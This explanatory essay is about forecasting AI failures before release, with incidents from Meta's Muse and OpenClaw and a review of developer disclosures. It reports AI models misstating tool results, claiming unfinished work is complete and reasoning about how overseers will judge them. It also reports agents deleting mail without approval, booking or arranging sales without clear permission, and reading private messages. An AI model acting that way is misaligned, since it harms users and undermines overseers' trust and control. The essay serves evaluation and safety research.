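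Even a small change in wording can make a harmful answer much more likely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to trick the model under test. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B was 0.02% when the request was about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 45% when it was about how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". A tester who had tried only the original wording would have judged the model safe on this question.

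### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation is an attempt to get representative tests by using what people have already written. OpenAI announced it in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The developer picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and removes everything after it.
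2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. The developer fixes a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and measures how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer applies the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compares the result with the forecast.

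The last step sets the method apart from most safety tests, which produce scores that nobody can directly compare with what happens later.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, which used the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence, and nine concerned misalignment, such as claiming to have finished work that was not done. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

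The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from almost exact to badly wrong. This selection gives rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
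| Stating facts that its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method at its best. Someone who assumed that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor would have missed a threefold rise in false statements about tools, an important failure for an agent. The last row shows the worst error, an underestimate of about 21-fold for a behaviour OpenAI calls "calculator hacking".

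### How good the forecasts were

A developer's simplest question is whether a problem will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from their simulation with OpenAI's standard tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the harmful-content categories that both methods covered, the simulation got the direction right in 92% of cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54% for the standard tests.

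Those percentages stand for 12 of 13 cases for the simulation and 7 of 13 for the standard tests. Three of the standard tests' six misses concerned extremism, where the tests found no failures in either the old or the new model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation would have been right in nine of ten and the standard tests in seven. The simulation's lead also narrows when small changes are included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the standard tests in 16.

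Forecasts made before release were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. This is accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a rare one, but it may not be enough to decide whether a product meets a strict limit.

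For GPT-5.4, the simulation's average score was no better than that of a much simpler forecast, which assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Williams and colleagues explain that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours the simpler forecast. Where rates changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 categories. But a developer learns which rates have changed only after release, so it can't decide in advance to trust the simulation for those categories alone.

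The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and these did not do significantly better than either alternative. The published figures come from new forecasts, which they registered on 20 April after improving the simulation. GPT-5.4 had been released by then, but no one on the team had looked at the results. The team also found an error that had made the standard tests' forecasts look worse than they were. After they corrected it, the simulation's advantage over those tests in predicting rates was only just statistically significant, and Williams and colleagues say that readers should not treat it as confirmation.

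There is reason to expect better forecasts. To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with its real record. Any difference must come mainly from the simulation, because the model and the users are the same. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has since fixed this difference.

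The audit for new misbehaviour has less evidence behind it. Williams and colleagues found that it would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before release. But they established this only after release, and calculator hacking is the only significant new misalignment they know of in the ChatGPT traffic from that period. One fairly common behaviour is not enough to estimate how often the audit would miss rarer ones.

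### Whether the model notices the replay

Replaying real conversations seems to remove most of the clues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each one came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests. Obvious clues in those tests included exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py".

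The researchers also looked for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how its overseers will judge it. This occurred in 0.12% of real conversations but in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. Simulated conversations were close to real ones on this measure too. These results come from ordinary chats, in which the model only had to write one reply. An agent that works through a long task in a simulated account would have many more chances to notice something odd.

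### Agents and simulated tools

For anyone interested in agents, the study's main limitation is that its results mostly describe people chatting with an assistant. The forecasts above exclude traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues also left out employees' conversations, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files, and used data only from people who had agreed to let OpenAI improve its models with it.

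Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent's next step depends on files, websites and accounts that have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, and another language model simulated the tools' response to each command.

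When the tool simulator had no further help, a judge model that saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one in only 11.6% of cases. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge was then wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. But the judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might still have found differences.

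The team also compared GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour with its real record among employees, and the rates were similar. This is good evidence that the simulation was realistic for that kind of work, but weaker evidence that the method can predict how a different model will behave, since a new model may take actions whose results aren't in the old record. Code is also unusually easy to copy. A developer can restore files to an earlier version, but can't do the same with a shop's stock or a colleague's attitude.

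### Testing with public conversations

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's private chatbot conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%. Public data can therefore give outsiders a useful but imprecise check on a chatbot.

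Prediction works much less well for agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work than for the rest. These six include lying about tools and falsely promising to work in the background. In about two-thirds of their WildChat sample, the user wrote no more than two messages, and such conversations have little in common with an agent's long tasks. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which makes it harder to tell a lie from a mistake.

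### Failures too rare to appear

A simulation can measure only what turns up in its sample. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At 10 million tasks a day, a failure just below that rate would still happen almost 50 times a day.

The limit for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour is higher. With about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could rule out only new types that occur in more than roughly 0.003% of conversations, or one in 35,000. This assumes that the audit finds every type that appears at least ten times. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

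Researchers have looked for ways to estimate failure rates without waiting for the failures. Answers to the same question can vary, so a model that answers safely once may still have a small chance of answering dangerously. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models with downloadable weights. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, using its most likely words. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

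Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small chances to predict what would happen with many more requests. They estimated the probability that each test request would produce the behaviour, then looked at how that probability rises among the riskiest requests, which account for much of the danger. If the probability rises in a regular pattern from the riskiest 1% of requests to the riskiest 0.1%, a developer can extend the pattern to the riskiest 0.001%, or about one request in 100,000.

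The method works on a transformed version of the probability, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores will often lie close to a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of requests with a score of at least ψ. Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extended the line to larger n.

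Suppose, for example, that the riskiest 1% of requests each have at least a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10⁶ chance. The exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the line holds, it falls by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold. It would be 4.5 for the riskiest 0.01% and about 3.4 for the riskiest 0.001%, or roughly a 1 in 2,400 chance. A test of 1,000 requests would probably produce no dangerous answer, but it would still provide the information needed to predict one.

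Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical model did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions.

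They also tried to forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were fairly accurate, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and an agent with real tools might act differently. None of the experiments went beyond a thousandfold increase in scale. Forecasts that rest on ten data points also depend heavily on which requests happen to be in the sample.

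Angell and colleagues have since reduced the number of samples needed to estimate these probabilities. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, then collect harmful answers from the altered version. They weight each answer by how likely the original model is to write it compared with the altered one. For example, an answer that the original is a thousand times less likely to give counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The average over all the samples estimates the original model's failure rate. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

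The technique requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own models but most outside testers can't. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. They explain how to extend it to longer exchanges by adding a simulated user, but the estimate would then depend on how realistic that user is. For an agent, the simulation would need realistic tools as well.

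### Products with no earlier traffic

All these forecasts assume that future requests will resemble the ones in the sample. Jones and colleagues varied the number of requests but not their kind, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may use models in new ways. Williams and colleagues took conversations with one ChatGPT model and replayed them with the next, so the product stayed much the same. They caution that their results are not evidence that the method can handle "step-changes in model affordances", meaning large changes in what a model can do.

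A wholly new agent product is a change of this kind. Its developer may have billions of chatbot conversations, but hardly any in which the model could pay a bill. Replaying a conversation about an overdue bill would show what advice the new model gives, but not whether the agent would pay the bill twice if it had access to the user's bank account. The developer could add a simulated bank to the old conversation, but the user wrote those messages to a chatbot and might have asked an agent for something different. The developer can't even forecast that failure rates will stay the same, because there is no earlier version to take them from.

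The developer can use data from the most similar existing product, but this helps only with the parts the two products share. Jones and colleagues suggest a small beta test as a source of realistic requests. If 500 people each gave the agent 20 tasks, the developer could replay those 10,000 requests with later versions to forecast their failures, but would have had no such forecast for the version the 500 people used.

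## What happened when agents reached people's own accounts?

Muse, a personal agent from Meta, is the sort of wholly new product whose failures are hardest to forecast. It works in its user's email, calendar and messages, browses the web and acts through outside accounts. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026, and it soon topped the US iPhone app download chart, as Pearl (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*. By mid-November, people had downloaded it more than 10 million times. Reporters, security researchers and Meta employees have described several failures from its first ten weeks. An earlier case, in February 2026, involved a different agent and a single inbox, but its cause is easier to trace.

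### Flaws in Muse's isolation

Each user's Muse runs on Meta's servers in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, which is supposed to keep the agent away from Meta's internal systems and other people's agents. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta's engineers found several flaws in this isolation in the weeks before the launch. At least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive company databases. Several were in the Linux software that Meta uses to run the virtual machines, so no test of the AI model would have revealed them.

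Koebler saw an internal post in which three Meta executives described the repairs. The work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after the public had access. An anonymous source at Meta complained of "half-baked protections" rushed out to meet the launch date. Meta said it was proud of its work to make Muse safe. Koebler notes that a late security push is not unusual for a major product. The article describes what an attacker could have done, not an actual attack.

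### A sale the seller didn't know about

Later in September, Matt Robb let Muse handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. Screenshots he posted show Muse negotiating with a buyer, agreeing a price, giving out Robb's address and arranging a pickup. Robb said he hadn't realised anyone was coming.

*This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authority that Robb had already given it. Meta was investigating. If Robb had agreed to let Muse complete sales, the software may have worked as designed, since a buyer needs an address to collect an item. He could still have been surprised, because agreeing to sell an item online is different from agreeing to a stranger's visit at a particular time. Meta warns new users that Muse may make mistakes, and its terms hold users responsible for what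 Muse does, but Robb would not have learned from either to expect a visitor.

### Shared conversations that strangers could find

In October, Meta suspended a feature that let people share Muse conversations through a link. Anyone with the link could open the page without an account. Each link contained a random identifier too long to guess, but Meta had put the identifier and the conversation's title in the hostname, the part of a web address that names the computer to contact.

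TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) explains why this mattered. Before a browser opens a page, it has to look up the hostname in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. Some companies record these lookups and sell access to the archive, which security staff use to investigate attacks. The title and the identifier could therefore end up in a searchable database the first time a recipient opened a shared link.

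Claroc, a security firm, searched one of these archives and found more than 6,800 links. It opened only a few hundred of the pages. Most were unremarkable, but others included a small-business owner's loan application, a company's revenue review for its chief executive and a calendar of employees' holidays. Claroc did not ask the people concerned whether they had meant the pages to be public. It saw no sign of misuse but could not tell whether anyone else had found the links.

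Claroc reported the flaw to Meta on 8 October and published its findings ten days later. According to *Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026), Meta said it would suspend the feature on 20 October, after a journalist asked about it. A check the same day found that none of 40 previously open pages still worked. The page titles remain in the DNS archives, though, and a title that mentions a named firm's loan application reveals the application even if the page no longer opens. Cornelißen calls the case a design error rather than a hack, and the agent itself had done nothing wrong.

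### How Muse read Signal messages

The most detailed account of Muse's failures is a Reuters article published on 18 November, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026). Paul reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described Muse doing things they did not want. Many of the posts came from a group where staff report problems to the team that builds Muse.

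One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She did not remember giving Muse access to other apps. A colleague who had been similarly surprised replied that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones.

Muse could do this without breaking Signal's encryption. End-to-end encryption stops anyone from reading a message between the sender's device and the recipient's, but the recipient's phone has to decrypt the message to display it. If the phone shows the text in a notification, an app with access to notifications can read it.

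Paul described the employee's post to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, and worked with them to reproduce what she had seen. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several kinds of device. Meta provides a "Connector" tool through which users link the apps they want Muse to use, but Muse got the messages without it:

- On an Android phone, it used its permission to read notifications.
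- On an Apple laptop, it combined permission to take screenshots with accessibility settings, which Apple provides so that people with disabilities can operate their computers.
- On an iPhone, the same requests failed, as Constantin (2026) adds in *'An extreme privacy violation': Meta staff flag Muse agent mishaps*.

The outside test is stronger evidence than the employee's post alone because the testers deliberately reproduced the result and identified the permissions involved. They showed that Muse could still reach Signal messages in November. Because they asked Muse to read the messages, their test doesn't measure how often it does so unasked.

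Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. According to Ma's *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (2026), the company also said that Android users must opt in before any app can read their notifications, and that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen. This conflicts with the employee's statement that the Android permission was on by default. Perhaps some people accepted it during setup and forgot. Someone who lets an assistant see notifications may not realise that these include private messages from an app they never connected.

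### Leaked data or invented data

Other employees received messages that seemed meant for somebody else, about childcare, career advice and orders they had not placed. One man used Muse to check the weather and tides for fishing. It listed his balances as $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab, although he had never discussed banking with it. He feared he was seeing another customer's accounts.

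In early November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team gave the staff a different explanation: Muse appeared to be making up messages in response to built-in prompts to engage people between sessions. He said these messages tended to be about uncomfortable topics such as money and security. Roberts also said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, or things the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them.

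Reuters could not establish whether Muse was sending people other users' data or inventing it. Ma writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but does not say who confirmed this. The exact amounts don't show which happened, because a language model can invent a balance to the cent as easily as a round number. Meta could check its records to see whether those figures were in the text the model received, but outsiders can't, and the fisherman would see the same message in either case.

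The explanation also doesn't cover every complaint. Constantin mentions an employee who said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If the booking was real, Muse did more than invent a message.

Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said Meta conducts extensive internal testing. Meta told Ma that staff testing is meant to produce this kind of feedback, and that employees have access to versions of Muse and some functions that the public does not. Some of the reported failures may therefore never have affected customers, but the difference also makes staff use weaker evidence that the public version is safe. This difference is less likely to explain the Signal result, because the outside testers presumably used the public version. The posts Paul reviewed all date from after the launch, so they don't show what employees found or missed before it.

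### An inbox too large for the instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on alignment at Meta, wrote on X that an agent had deleted messages from her inbox. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on its user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, but when she gave the agent her real one, it began deleting messages without approval. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

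Yue blamed compaction, the summarising of older text when a session grows too long for the model. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she wrote that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. If a summary keeps the instruction to tidy the inbox but drops the condition to wait for approval, what remains looks like permission to delete.

A hypothetical example shows why tests on the small inbox did not reveal the problem. Suppose the model can hold 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an average email takes up 500. A test inbox of 100 emails uses 50,000 tokens, so the program never has to summarise anything. A real inbox of 5,000 emails uses 2.5 million and would require at least 12 summaries. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping the instruction, it would survive all 12 only 54% of the time. Yue could not have detected this risk on the small inbox,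 even after weeks of successful tests.

Yue's own diagnosis is plausible, but agents also sometimes ignore instructions that are still in their context. Giving OpenClaw permission to read her mail but not change it would have been a more dependable safeguard, because the mail service would have blocked the deletions whether the agent had forgotten her instruction or ignored it. Yue called the episode a rookie mistake, but she studies AI alignment for a living, so other users will surely make it too.

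### Which tests would have caught these failures

Most of these failures came to light in real use, but few of them needed millions of users.

| Failure | How it came to light | Earliest test likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the virtual machines | Meta's engineers found them before launch | Laboratory security test |
| Address given to a buyer | The seller posted screenshots | Staff trial with people who had not worked on Muse |
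| Share links in DNS archives | A security firm searched an archive | Laboratory review of how the links are built |
| Access to Signal messages | An employee received a reminder | Laboratory test on a phone with other apps installed |
| Bank balances and other stray messages | Employees complained after launch | Laboratory test lasting days, with false data planted in each account |
| Unapproved Airbnb booking | An employee complained after launch | Unclear, because the cause is not public |
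| Deleted inbox | The user watched it happen | Laboratory test on a full-size inbox |

Planted data could also have shown whether the stray messages were leaks. If a developer gives each test account a different false bank balance, then a balance that turns up in another account has leaked, and the model has made up any balance that belongs to no account.

The Marketplace sale is harder to reproduce in a laboratory. A simulated buyer could show whether Muse gives out an address, but only real sellers can show whether people understand what they have authorised. Employees could be those sellers, provided that they are selling their own belongings and don't already know how the product handles a sale.

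Wide use may still be necessary to find very rare failures. If Muse invented a bank balance once in every million of its built-in prompts, a thousand test accounts receiving three prompts a day each would produce one such message about every 11 months. Two million users receiving prompts at the same rate would get about six a day. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the real rate is anywhere near this low. Judging by the number of staff complaints, stray messages as a whole were probably more common, at least in the versions that employees used.

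These tests are also easier to think of now than before the failures. In August, a tester would have had to pick out a phone with Signal on it from thousands of possible combinations of apps and permissions. There is less excuse for missing the inbox test, because anyone could have predicted that a real inbox would be bigger than a toy one.

No test before release could have fully predicted how other companies would respond. Ma reports that JPMorgan Chase won't let agents act in its customers' accounts and that Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site. An agent that had worked perfectly on a copy of Amazon's site would now fail on the real one. Apple changed its operating system in November to give people more control over how agents use their data, after a magazine columnist accused Muse of reading private chats on his Mac.

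### Why these cases give no failure rate

Muse's failure rate can't be calculated from public figures, because neither the number of failures nor the number of tasks is public. Dividing Reuters' two dozen posts by 10 million downloads would be meaningless, because the posts came from employees, most of the downloads did not, and a download is not a task. Around a quarter of the people who have set up Muse accounts return each day, according to Meta figures that Paul cites, but some may ask for one thing and others for twenty.

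The same news reports could fit a very wide range of failure rates. Suppose that Muse carried out 700 million tasks in its first ten weeks and that 25 failures became public. If those were all the failures, the rate would be one in 28 million tasks. If only one failure in 10,000 became public, there would have been 250,000 failures, or one in every 2,800 tasks. People are more likely to post about a stranger at the door than about a slightly wrong calendar entry, and they can't report a failure they never notice.

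The cases are still evidence that particular failures can happen, and the Signal test shows that at least one was repeatable. Meta could probably estimate how common these failures are by counting Muse's tasks and checking a random sample, since Muse runs on Meta's servers. OpenClaw runs on its users' own computers, so there may be no complete count of its tasks.

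## What do developers disclose about the limits of their testing, and what should they?

People deciding whether to connect a mailbox to an agent can't measure the agent's failure rate themselves, so they depend on what the developer publishes. Meta gives new Muse users a very brief warning that the agent may make mistakes. OpenAI's system cards contain dozens of test results but often leave out what a reader would need to apply them to a particular mailbox. At the end of 2025, most of the best-known agents had no system card of their own.

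### What the makers of 30 agents had published

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the most careful count. They used language models to find 95 candidates and kept 30. To qualify, an agent had to work towards broad goals with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer and cope with vague instructions. The public had to be able to use it for general purposes without programming skills. The agent or its developer also had to be prominent, for example because the developer was worth at least $1 billion. The list has 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents to automate their work.

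Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and at least one colleague checked each entry. They did not test the agents. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Eight of the fields concern safety, including safeguards, safety evaluations, third-party testing and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields. The safety fields make up 18% of the table but contain 59% of its blanks.

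- Four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
- Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 agents.
- For 23 agents, there was no public information about third-party testing.
- Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, often without any safety results beside them.

The first figure is open to dispute, because a case study in the same paper lists only two agents with their own card, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, so the gap is not limited to simple agents, for which a full evaluation may be too much to expect.

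A company with a blank entry may still have run tests and kept the results private or shown them only to customers. This might partly explain why the business platforms had the most blanks (66% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for chat products). Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi had information in only one.

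The count stops at 31 December 2025, so it doesn't include Muse or dots, and practice may have changed since then. More recent system cards show what a few large developers now disclose, but not how common such disclosure is.

### What OpenAI's disclosures include and leave out

The ChatGPT agent card is unusual because parts of it describe tests of the agent's own tasks, such as asking before a purchase. OpenAI also published results that were worse for the new product than for the old one. ChatGPT agent was supposed to refuse high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers. It did so 89% of the time, compared with 98% for the newer version of Operator.

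Developers report most of the percentages for these tests without the number of trials. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 100% of financial transactions, but readers can't tell how many transactions were tested. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 6% with 50 transactions and 0.06% with 5,000.

The card does discuss statistical uncertainty in its section on dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the model's attempts at each problem. OpenAI warned readers, few of whom would otherwise notice, that this can make the intervals too narrow, especially when a model passes nearly every attempt or nearly none. If a model passes all of its attempts, every resample will contain only passes, so the interval shrinks to exactly 100% however few attempts there were.

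OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model that many products use. Its introduction states that, except where noted, the results come from evaluations "in an offline setting", meaning outside the live product. This limit is important, but readers have to work out for themselves what it means for an agent with access to their email. OpenAI collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners, but the introduction doesn't describe what they reported. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same model with more computing power, but it tested Pro separately where it thought the difference could matter.

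The card is more informative where OpenAI replayed recent conversations, because it gives a rate, what the rate applies to and some idea of how far to trust it. OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies, or about one in 1,800, might break its harassment policy if no other safeguards were in place. It described the method as experimental, said the estimates sometimes had "significant biases" and expected the real rate to be lower because the product has other safeguards.

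OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in the monitor that checks its coding agents for misbehaviour. The monitor rates each case from 0 to 4, and people mainly review those rated 3 or 4. To simulate unanticipated kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the descriptions of known categories from the monitor's instructions, one at a time. The monitor still rated 95% of the level-3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3 or above. Reviewers might therefore never see many cases of a new kind of serious misbehaviour. OpenAI said it was developing further checks to catch them.

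Dots are harder to test thoroughly. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, which allows about eight million pairs of apps. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes safeguards such as rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. These may well prevent a lot of harm, but a customer would also need to know how often the check misses an action it should have stopped.

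The sales pitch was much less cautious. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* quotes Altman telling developers that people could delegate ambitious work to a dot as they would to "a chief of staff". Someone who hears only this comparison has little reason to ask which of the 4,000 apps anyone has tested.

### What a useful statement would contain

Researchers have proposed many formats for documenting AI systems. Staufer and colleagues list model cards, factsheets, "AI nutrition facts" and others, but they know of nothing comparable for agents apart from the cards in the two editions of their own index. A useful statement about an agent could be short if it covered seven points:

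| Point | Why readers need it | Partial example |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The product on sale may be a different one | OpenAI's explanation of which GPT-5.5 results also stand for Pro |
| Operating envelope | Results may not hold for other accounts or tasks | The restrictions on ChatGPT agent's terminal at launch |
| Number and kind of trials | A clean record of eight tasks is weaker than one of 8,000 | The eight manual privacy tests of ChatGPT agent |
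| Who the test users were | Staff and volunteers may be unlike the customers | The nearly 200 early-access partners for GPT-5.5 |
| What nobody tested | Readers tend to assume that any permitted use is safe | OpenAI's note that its prompt-injection results left out the product's other safeguards |
| Failure rates with uncertainty | "Rare" can mean one in 100 or one in a million | The 0.056% estimate for GPT-5.5, with its warning about bias |
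| Changes since testing | An update can make old results misleading | The dated list of changes in the GPT-6 Astra card |

Untested uses are probably the most awkward thing for a developer to disclose, because the list can never be complete and the marketing department is likely to object to it. But the developer usually knows the largest gaps, such as languages it left out of testing or a type of account it never tried. It should list those first, particularly if the product allows those uses.

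Developers need to keep their disclosures current after publication. In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to the Astra card to explain that it had updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Without such a note, a reader might mistake a change in the test for a change in the model. Old pages also need dates and labels. OpenAI now marks its launch post for ChatGPT agent as outdated.

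### A model statement for an email agent

Suppose a company sells an email agent called Pigeon. All the details below are invented, but a developer could collect every one of them.

> **Pigeon 3.1: what we tested and what we didn't.** Pigeon sorts your email and drafts replies. It sends a message only after you approve it. In October 2026, 400 volunteers, none of whom worked for us, used Pigeon 3.1 with their own email for four weeks and gave it 24,000 tasks. Most were office workers under 50. All of them wrote in English and used Gmail or Outlook, with no other apps connected except a calendar. In 12 tasks, or one in 2,000, Pigeon addressed a message to the wrong person and the user approved it. The true rate is probably between one in 1,100 and one in 3,900. Pigeon never deleted a message without approval, but our test can't rule out a rate as high as one in 8,000. An outside company also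 sent Pigeon 500 emails with hidden instructions, and Pigeon followed nine of them. A determined attacker may succeed more often. We haven't tested Pigeon with shared mailboxes, languages other than English, or shopping or payment apps, or for more than four weeks. On 20 November, we changed how Pigeon summarises long conversations. We then repeated our laboratory tests but not the trial with volunteers.

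This statement takes about a minute to read. From it, a customer who gives Pigeon 15 tasks a week can work out that Pigeon has roughly a one-in-three chance of sending at least one message to the wrong person within a year. Someone who handles medical records might decide that this is too high, while someone who mostly arranges football practice probably wouldn't mind. "Pigeon may make mistakes" would be quicker to read, but it would be equally true of an agent that fails at one task in ten and one that fails at one in a million, and it wouldn't help anyone decide what to check.

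If all 12 wrong addresses came from two people with unusually messy contact lists, the range for this error would be wider, so the company should also publish how many of the 400 users had the problem. It could put this number, the attack methods and the definition of a "task" in a longer document for readers who want to check its work, and leave them out of the short version.

### Whether people act on warnings

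The simplest argument for publishing all this is that people could make an informed choice. That assumes they read the statement, and research on other products suggests many won't. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join a made-up social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. The researchers had also planted clauses in the terms of service, including one in which users gave up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of participants missed them.

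People are more likely to heed a warning that interrupts them when they are about to do something risky. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million security warnings in web browsers. Firefox users ignored only about a tenth of the warnings about malicious software and phishing, and Chrome users ignored about a quarter. When the warning was about a problem with a site's encrypted connection, Firefox users ignored about a third and Chrome users ignored 70%. The browsers have different users, which may explain some of the gap, but Akhawe and Felt concluded that a warning's design can make a large difference.

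Neither study involved AI agents, but they suggest that Pigeon's makers should not rely on a page that people see once during setup. The most useful fact would be better placed beside the "Send" button, where Pigeon could highlight an address the user has never written to before. If people had to check every address in every message, they would probably soon approve them all without looking.

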